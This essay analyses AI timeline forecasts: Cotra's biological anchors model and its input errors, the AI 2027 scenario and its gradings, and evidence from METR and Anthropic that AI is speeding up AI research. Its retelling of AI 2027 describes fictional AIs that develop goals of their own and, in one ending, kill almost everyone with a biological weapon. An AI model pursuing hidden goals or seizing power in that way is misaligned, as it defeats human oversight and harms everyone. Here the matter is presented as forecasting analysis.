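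Yudkowsky also expected researchers to find a new method long before brute force became affordable. Alexander finds that this had not happened by early 2026, and that progress had mostly followed the measurable trends Cotra relied on. But Yudkowsky argued that 2050 was too late either way, because existing methods would succeed quickly or somebody would find better ones. If the current forecasts are right, he was right that 2050 was too late but wrong about why.

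### Cotra's revision of 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She noted that this change implies a likelihood ratio of about three. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

Part of the revision came from correcting her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She had assumed 10¹⁷ FLOP and now thought the true figure was nearly ten times higher. In the ten-orders example, that correction alone brings the date forward by about two and a half years.

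A larger part of the revision came from changing the target. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of machine-learning research and engineering, because the resulting systems would soon build the rest. She also thought developers could train such a system mostly on short tasks, which favours the anchors that need less compute. These arguments are reasonable, but they make the 2040 date partly a forecast of an easier event, so it isn't simply the 2052 forecast updated with better data.

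Cotra acknowledged that she was tempted to change her forecast too slowly, because a big change would make her earlier view look less reasonable. Most of her friends already expected AI soon, which pulled her the other way. A commenter on the post asked whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it doubled every year.

### Which inputs were wrong

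The reader had found the biggest error. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with Epoch AI's figures, and Alexander's retrospective uses that comparison. The table combines Crox's comparison with Cotra's own correction of the starting price. Effective compute is raw computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

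| Input | Cotra in 2020 | Later evidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | Nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP | Almost ten times too low |
| Price trend | Halves every 2.5 years | About the same | Small |
| Spending | Rapid growth | About the same | Small |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Increasing | Too slow |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Up 30% a year | Up 200% a year | Far too slow |
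| Effective compute | 3.6 times a year | 10.7 times a year | Far too slow |

Every large error made the forecast date too late. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 system. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years because researchers could work directly on that benchmark, which they could not do for transformative AI. She wrote that she had done very little research on the subject and expected many readers to change the figure.

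Later work showed that the measured speed varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was an easy task, for which researchers had already found most of the savings. Much more remained to be found at the frontier, so Cotra's adjustment went in the wrong direction. At the study's own rate, the gap in the example closes in 20 years. Her adjustment therefore accounts for five or six of the years between the 26-year and 13-year answers, and the study's choice of task accounts for the other seven.

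A commenter on Astral Codex Ten defended her by saying that no other study of algorithmic progress existed. That is nearly true, though she knew of an older survey of six fields that mostly predated modern machine learning. The threefold rate is also an estimate, not a direct count. Such estimates have risen from about 1.7x a year in 2020 to 2x in 2022 and 3x by 2025, and they could change again.

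Her forecast of raw computation was much better. At her original prices, a $1 billion training run in 2025 would have used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. The match was partly luck, because at the price she adopted in 2022 the same money would have bought nearly ten times as much computation.

After 2025, however, Cotra assumes that raw computation grows only 1.9-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models is growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the fivefold pace can last only while developers devote a growing share of their chips to the largest runs or make those runs longer. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) lists longer training, which Cotra left out, as one cause of the growth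 in compute since 2018.

According to Alexander, two early critics came close to identifying the problem. A blogger who writes as Nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one assumption, that chips would keep getting cheaper, and mentioned the flimsy algorithmic forecast almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also objected that she had entered the trends as single values rather than ranges. Her uncertainty about the anchors covered more than twenty orders of magnitude, yet the model gave less than a 10% chance to the dates that many forecasters now think most likely.

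### Correcting a model part by part

When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the forecast date moved to about 2030. A bare forecast of "AI by 2050" has no stated inputs to change, so a critic can disagree with it or wait to see if it comes true, but can't find out which belief behind it was mistaken.

Separating the inputs also helps people who disagree find the source of their disagreement. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, fed forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament into Cotra's model. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compared these inputs with Cotra's and found that much of the difference came from how fast computation would get cheaper. The tournament's price forecasts for 2024 and 2030 already looked badly wrong, so the post gave them little weight, using evidence from the 2020s to settle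 part of a disagreement about mid-century.

Adjustable inputs also let someone who wants a particular date find a parameter that usually yields it. Alexander remarks that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this is weak support because the people who share that impression have seen the same trends. Better evidence is that Epoch AI measures those trends for their own sake, and that the corrected model makes a new prediction that could fail. The judgment on Cotra's date is still provisional because it compares her forecast with newer forecasts, not with the actual arrival of transformative AI. The judgment on her algorithmic rate is firmer because it compares a forecast with measurements.

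These corrections don't test the anchors themselves, but the growth of training runs is starting to test them. Grok 4's developers had algorithms roughly 3⁵, or 243, times as efficient as those of 2020, so its training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is at least ten times the central estimate for the lifetime anchor, yet world economic growth has not sped up. A system's effect on growth would naturally take some time to appear, but Cotra seems to have been right to give that anchor only 5% weight.

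If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, the largest run will pass the short-horizon anchor in 2028, the medium-horizon anchor around the end of 2030 and the long-horizon anchor in 2033. Faster growth also weakens Yudkowsky's objection, because the choice of anchor changes the forecast less. Switching from the short-horizon anchor to the evolution anchor adds 23 years at the slower rates in the example and about nine at this rate. The later dates would be delayed if spending neared Cotra's ceiling. If a run passes the equivalent of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP using 2020 methods and economic growth has not taken off several years later, the anchor she weighted most heavily will have been too low.

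## The AI 2027 scenario and its graders

Cotra's model gives a date but little detail about what happens around it. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that describes the next few years of AI almost month by month, with figures for revenue, computing power and test scores. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, who reviewed Cotra's model on Astral Codex Ten, made the drafts readable, and Eli Lifland built much of the accompanying forecasting model. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has since graded the scenario twice.

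### The story and the forces behind it

Lifland retells the plot in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Until the end of 2026, AI systems mostly get better at writing code, and by early 2026 AI software improves 1.5 times as fast with their help as it would with human researchers alone. In early 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task its best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. China steals one of the company's models. OpenBrain's systems then improve their successors, and within about a year they go from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Staff notice signs that the systems have goals of their own, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on, robots build more robots, and in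 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it pauses for a few months, switches to a safer design and happens to get the AIs' goals right.

Apart from the vote, the large forces driving the plot are feedback in AI research and rivalry between the United States and China. The authors thought the ending in which the company races on was more likely, and wrote the other partly to show what success might look like.

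A scenario is harder to score than a forecast, because every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the exact goals their fictional AIs adopt. The year in the title was their single most likely year, not their median, because the later years together had more probability. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gives the median dates for a superhuman coder, as of publication, as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2030 for Lifland, both later than the story's date of March 2027.

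### The timeline model

The simpler of the two models behind the date extends a trend measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR gives programming tasks to AI systems and measures how long skilled people take on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. In early 2025 the best system managed 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The modellers estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need and calculated when the trend would reach it. Lifland's estimate of that horizon was ten years of human work, while a colleague's was six weeks.

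They also had to choose the shape of the trend. They gave 45% of the weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and 45% to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The rest went to slower growth. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after t months is

H = H₀ / (1 − αt/T)^k, where k = ln 2 / −ln(1 − α)

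With α at 0.1, k is about 6.6. The denominator reaches zero at t = T/α, making the horizon infinite. For a first doubling of 4.5 months, this happens at 45 months, or early 2029. The curve is closely related to von Foerster's population curve and follows Roodman's growth equation, with B at about 0.15.

The table shows how much the results depend on the shape. It starts from 15 minutes in April 2025, counts a working month as 167 hours, and leaves out the model's further speed-up from AI's help with research.

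| Horizon needed | Doublings | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 10 | January 2029 | September 2027 |
| Ten years | 16 | May 2031 | May 2028 |

The two modellers' requirements differ 80-fold. This difference moves the date by only eight months on the accelerating curve, but by more than two years on the exponential curve.

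Lifland's main argument for acceleration is that an AI better than people at every coding task would have an unlimited horizon, and a curve can reach infinity on a finite date only by accelerating. He also thinks that going from a hundred-year task to a five-hundred-year one takes few new skills, because both depend on planning and catching one's own mistakes, whereas going from one minute to five takes many separate pieces of knowledge. He grants that the shape of the curve is hard to set and that people disagree wildly about the requirement. His argument supports acceleration at some point, but the date depends on acceleration having begun by 2025, which the argument doesn't show.

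### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He pointed out that the accelerating curve reaches infinity on the same date whatever the starting horizon. Someone had already changed the starting value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder stayed in 2026. The AI 2027 team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the systems are. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it means that the date depends on the current doubling time and the 10% figure, and the team had given no range of uncertainty for the 10% figure.

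titotal then fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. Both had three adjustable parameters and both matched the data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. He went on to draw six curves that a reasonable person could defend, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from 2026 to never. The authors liked this part and wrote that it would have been at home on their own blog. They still thought that a rough model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thought much of the dispute came down to how closely a model has to match past data, and that titotal sometimes asked too much. With so few points, though, even a close match would have been weak support.

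The most damaging finding was an error in how the model interpolated AI's effect on the speed of research. The model assumed that AI already made research about 1.1 times as fast and would make it 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders existed. Halfway between them, the code used the geometric mean of the two numbers, 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives 1.87. When titotal ran the faulty version backwards, it implied that AI had slowed research in earlier years. Fixing this error alone delayed the median by nine months.

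The AI 2027 team paid two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, $500 each. With all the corrections, the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The median wait from publication roughly doubled, from 28 months to 55.

The corrections weakened the timeline model more than the story, because the story's date did not come from the model. Lifland told AXRP that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in early 2024, before METR had published its trend, and that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much work. The model mainly served to explain the authors' reasoning, so its errors don't refute the date, and its original output was never independent evidence for it.

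### The grading of February 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with actual events. They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. Overall, they estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
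| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The SWE-bench miss is larger than it looks because the best score was already 72% when the scenario came out. AI 2027 predicted a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. Forecasters in a survey on AI progress in 2025 also aimed too high. They predicted 88% by the end of the year, and the best score was 81%.

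Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. For instance, AI companies advertised personal assistants that booked trips, and few people used them, as the scenario predicted. Some of these successes are weak evidence for the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that its account of how companies train AI to follow a written specification was already true when they published it, so that success has a likelihood ratio of 1.

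The overall figure also depends on how the graders average. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven ran at full pace and the other eight, spread over four categories, ran at half pace, the plain average would be 73%, but the average of the five categories would be 60%. In the real data, averaging by category gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* defends the category method in a footnote, on the grounds that its authors are mostly uncertain about what a given amount of computation can achieve, not how much there will be. That is a good reason, and the category method gives their own forecast the lower grade.

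The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The *AI 2027* website showed a graph with a line rising through METR's data. titotal found that the line did not come from the authors' model, and the authors later discovered that a bug had also given it the wrong shape, with horizons too long in 2025. Actual progress ran at 0.66 of the pace predicted by that line, but at 1.04 of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches superhuman coders in March 2027. The second curve better expresses what the authors believed, but they chose it after titotal's critique, when some of the 2025 results were already known. By the standard of pre-registration, the grade is 0.66, because readers saw the line on the website and Kokotajlo and Alexander had themselves compared new systems with it in public.

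The lowest grade, a pace of only 17%, went to uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up the work of improving AI software. The AI Futures Project says this is mostly because it overestimated uplift at the start. It told a reader that a METR study, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down, had not yet appeared when the scenario was written. The project now estimates that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the beginning of the year. If so, uplift rose about as fast as expected but from a lower starting point, and the 17% is arguably too harsh. Still, the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so an error in the level of uplift matters more than an error in a company's share price.

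Outsiders have graded the scenario with other methods. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that events were only about a month behind the scenario that September. But losing a month in roughly the first five means a pace of about 80%, which would delay the start of the takeoff by about five months if it continued. One independent observer tracked 53 predictions and by spring 2026 rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as only starting to show and 9 as not yet testable. The 27 in the first three groups are 51% of all the predictions, 61% of the testable ones and 87% of those with a clear verdict, so this success rate also depends on which predictions are counted.

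### The regrading and the new model

By August 2026 the grade had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Part of the rise is real, since revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario. But the update also removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so it no longer counted the SWE-bench miss. Removing old predictions makes sense for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it means the August figure isn't comparable with February's as a record of accuracy.

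The scenario's chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was mostly wrong. In it the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, and the AI Futures Project thought it would probably have heard by now if this had happened. It did find the best Chinese models about seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months in the story. The largest numerical error was in public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The AI Futures Project's chosen survey showed no change, and the group wondered whether it should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed plainly more prominent than a year before. That may be right, but Turchin's critics would recognise the temptation to change a measure after it fails. Lifland and his colleagues kept the failed measure in the published results, as a fair test requires.

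The same update revised the AI Futures Model, which was released at the end of 2025 to replace the earlier 2025 forecasting model. The new model has three stages, in which AI first automates coding, then the judgment about which experiments are worth running, and after that research speeds itself up. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the time horizons METR measures were doubling faster. Another was that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. Since the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's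 date has moved about a year and a half later and then back again, although the milestone changed slightly along the way.

In August the authors added two other ways to estimate the date, one from revenue and one from uplift. They prefer the uplift method, which assumes that the part of uplift above 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months gives late 2027. If the company needs an uplift of 32, as in the full model, the date is September 2028.

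A reader asked why any speed-up should mean that a company could do without its programmers. A tool that makes a programmer twenty times as fast may still produce nothing on its own. The full model assumes that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so at some point no task is left for people. The modellers think it unrealistic that some tasks would stay beyond AI for ever. A sceptic who thinks the last few tasks will take decades disagrees with that assumption, and the uplift recorded so far is not enough to tell which view is right.

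All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs. The forecasters concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own values. Intuition also accounts for much of the difference between their forecasts. Explaining why Kokotajlo's dates are earlier, the AI Futures Project attributed the biggest gap outside the model to a "pure vibes-level difference".

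The new forecasts also add the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without deliberate slowdowns. This makes them conditional predictions of the kind Popper allowed. But unless the forecasters specify what counts as a slowdown, a supporter could blame almost any regulation or pause if the predicted AI arrives late.

### Delays and errors

Both gradings use the pace to revise the scenario's dates. The authors count from the beginning of April 2025 and divide the scenario's waiting time by the pace:

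new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

In the scenario, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, starting 1.75 years after publication and ending 2.75 years after. At 65% of that pace, it would start 2.69 years after publication and end 4.23 years after, so it would last about 18 months instead of 12, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table applies the same formula to the other grades.

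| Pace | Source of the figure | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest category average, February | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of individual predictions, February | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of individual predictions, February | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 90% | Top of the range, August | March 2027 | April 2028 |

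The choice of average in February therefore moves the end of the takeoff by almost a year and a half. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect spending on computation and hiring to slow down, and after adjusting for this they get mid-2028 to mid-2030 from their 65% figure.

The formula assumes that delays grow in proportion to time, which the data did not establish. After nine months at 65% of the scenario's pace, reality had reached the scenario's six-month point, approximately, so it was about three months behind. The takeoff starts in spring 2027 if the gap stays at three months, and in December if it keeps growing at the same rate. The authors attribute the poor uplift grade to a line with the right slope and the wrong starting point, which describes a constant gap, and a multiplier is the wrong correction for that.

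The pace has also varied. In February the leading company's valuation was growing at 44% of the predicted speed, but by spring it was roughly back on schedule. Uplift had the worst grade in February, but by November it was five months ahead of the scenario, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

The 65% grade in February meant that progress was slower than in the scenario, but it was close to what Kokotajlo expected. His median of 2028 for the superhuman coder, converted into a pace in the same way, implies between 51% and 70%. Lifland's median of 2030 implies between 33% and 40%, so progress was faster than he had thought likely.

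The deeper problem is that a multiplier turns every late prediction into a delay. If an event predicted for one year after publication has not happened after two years, its pace is below 50%, and after ten years it is below 10%. The pace keeps falling but never reaches a value that means the prediction was false. A supporter can always set a later date, as Johansen and Sornette did when they moved the population singularity to 2052.

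The order of events and the causes that connect them remain testable. If the scenario's only error were that progress is slower overall, everything would be late by the same proportion. But the observer who followed the 53 predictions noticed that the dangers were arriving ahead of the abilities. In the scenario, a model able to find and exploit security flaws on a large scale appears in early 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown flaws about a year earlier, while several benchmark scores were late, so no single multiplier fits both. This doesn't refute the main theory, because hacking ability is a side effect in the scenario and not a step towards superintelligence, but it does show that the scenario got the relationship between general ability and one of its dangers wrong.

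The most important claim in AI 2027 is that superintelligence follows automated coding in about a year. At 65% of the scenario's pace that becomes 18 months, and Lifland's median in February was about two years. So if a company automates its coding and four years later no AI matches the best human experts across the board, the theory's central claim has failed, however late the automation came. To apply this test, outsiders have to know when coding was automated. AI 2027 defines that point by whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, which no company is likely to try. The test would need a measurable substitute, chosen beforehand, such as the share of an AI company's code changes that no human writes or reviews.

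### The essay from 2021

Kokotajlo had tried the same method before. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published the essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which told the story of each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would come first, followed by models that write notes to themselves before answering, and then groups of agents that call on one another and check the results. He also foresaw training runs costing over $100 million, AI revenue large enough to pay for them by 2023, useful AI assistants in 2026, and American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he put the restrictions in 2024, two years late. He expected hundreds of millions of people to talk to chatbots regularly, and more than a billion do. He said he had simply asked what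 the obvious next use of the existing technology would be, and that he was rather lucky with the exact years.

His misses were mostly about how people and institutions would behave. He predicted a flood of AI propaganda, and online communities so divided that liberals and conservatives would use separate internets. Neither happened on that scale, though Kokotajlo isn't sure how much hidden influence there has been. He also thought new chip factories would open sooner and ease the shortage. On the technical side, he wrongly predicted that companies would train their agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used programming, mathematics and web research.

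Like the other scenario, *AI 2027* has predicted the abilities and revenue of AI systems reasonably well, but the Chinese government's actions and public attention badly. Its later chapters depend heavily on the reactions of people and governments, including a theft by one state, another state's response and a committee vote.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is good evidence that he can foresee the order of technical developments. The strength of that evidence depends on how many other people wrote detailed scenarios that year, because readers mainly remember the one that came true. He gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score. When Collier asked how much his record should raise her confidence in *AI 2027*, he answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", and noted that the newer scenario covers less time but more technical transitions. None of the transitions he correctly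 predicted in 2021 required AI to do the research.

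## The theory that AI speeds up AI research

Roodman's growth model and the *AI 2027* scenario both assume that AI systems will do enough of the research on AI to speed up progress. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could then design better ones still, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

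Good's argument explains why improvement might continue, but not why it would speed up, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Later versions add a claim about how fast improvement happens, and they don't require the machine to surpass people at everything. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automated research produces many years' worth of progress in months.

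### When the loop runs away

Tom Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023. In a 2026 post, *Updates from METR report*, he breaks the feedback into three steps: better AI provides more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

The simplest version holds the number of chips fixed. Let A be the quality of the software, meaning how much useful work an AI system gets from a given chip, and let I be all the research done so far. Suppose

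A = I^r

so that doubling the total research multiplies software quality by 2^r. Once AI does all the research, the amount done each year is proportional to A, because software that is twice as good gets twice the work from the same chips. In suitable units,

dI/dt = A = I^r

The equation allows for ideas getting harder to find, because each doubling of I takes twice as much work as the one before. Each doubling also multiplies the AI workforce by 2^r. Successive doublings therefore take less time if r is above 1, because the workforce grows faster than the work required, and more time if r is below 1.

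| r | Effect on software of doubling all past research | Time for the next doubling of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times as good | 23% longer than the last |
| 1 | Twice as good | The same |
| 1.2 | 2.3 times as good | 13% shorter |
| 2 | Four times as good | Half as long |

Runaway progress therefore requires each doubling of research to more than double software quality. The equation is Roodman's, with B equal to r − 1, so for any r above 1, software quality reaches infinity on a finite date, as in the population curve. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes six months, that date is a little under four years away. Software can't improve without limit, so r must eventually fall, and the theory predicts an explosion only while r stays above 1.

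Chips complicate this, because researchers need them to test their ideas. A common way to combine the two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas formula:

research effort = (labour)^½ × (computation for experiments)^½

The exponents of one half give equal weight to labour and computation. If better software adds labour but no chips, doubling A raises research effort by only 41%, and the equation becomes dI/dt = I^(r/2). The value of r must now exceed 2, meaning each doubling of research must more than quadruple software quality. Better software also makes some experiments cheaper, so the true threshold probably lies between 1 and 2.

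Some economists go further and argue that extra researchers are nearly useless without extra chips because they spend their time waiting for results. Davidson finds it more plausible that the shortage of computation starts to matter only later. He also mentions algorithms that work only at a large scale, which researchers could not discover or use without bigger training runs.

### What the trials found

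In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to test whether AI helps programmers. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result counts against the theory for these developers and the tools of early 2025.

METR began a larger trial that August, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the data had become unreliable. In the raw data, AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (interval: 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include no effect.

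The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks METR had said to do without AI. Another admitted avoiding tasks that "AI can finish" in two hours but that would take 20 hours alone. Suppose a developer has two tasks like that and eight others that each take ten hours with or without AI. All ten take 120 hours by hand and 84 with AI, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the two tasks, the trial will show no saving.

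METR (2026) concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound. It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which put some people off, and developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. The pay is easy to raise, but developers become more reluctant to work without AI as the tools improve, so this kind of trial becomes least reliable in the situation the theory predicts. METR is considering alternatives, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

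### What staff say about themselves

Surveys avoid the problem of finding people who will work without AI, but they depend on people judging their own speed. METR (2026) surveyed AI use, and the median respondent reported that AI made them three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown. The trial studied different people, so both results can be right, but it also showed that developers' estimates of their own speed-up could be badly wrong.

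Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. Their estimates of how much AI speeds up coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, according to Lifland and colleagues, who suspected that the employees were exaggerating. But exaggerating by a constant factor wouldn't change the growth rate. If staff always reported twice the true gain, the gain rose from 12.5% to 150% rather than from 25% to 300%, which is still a twelvefold increase. The reported growth would be too high only if the exaggeration had increased, which could happen if employees were becoming more excited about their product.

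METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey cited in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. "Four times as productive" can also mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, proposes a strict meaning, in which the company would be equally happy if its technical staff lost all access to AI but each did four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood thought a gain of that size very unlikely and said it would radically shorten its forecasts if it came to believe the gain was real.

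Records of code are harder to exaggerate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, reasoned in a note that every standard economic model he tried implied AI had at least doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Kwa (2026) notes that some colleagues disagree. His assumption about quality is the weak point, because AI systems can write needlessly long code.

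### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of this evidence shows whether AI systems themselves are improving faster. To investigate this, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on models, computing power and headcount. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

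The main measure is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score of AI ability that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Anthropic calculates its own version, which includes models it has not released. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025. These are the results, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026):

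| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The central estimate is equivalent to making about two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or rival companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

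METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stressed how uncertain that guess was. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other developers. METR also says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The index shows that progress sped up, but most of the evidence about why is private.

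A company's public wording can also hide how large its own estimate is. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

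### From double the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Ajeya Cotra explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

She starts from effective compute, which grows through both training compute and better algorithms. Anthropic's training compute did not grow unusually fast, so algorithms must have supplied all the extra growth. Suppose that before the acceleration they supplied a share s of the growth in effective compute. For the total to grow twice as fast, algorithms must improve m times as fast, where

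(1 − s) + s × m = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

m is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two thirds. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate and AI's share of the credit are both uncertain.

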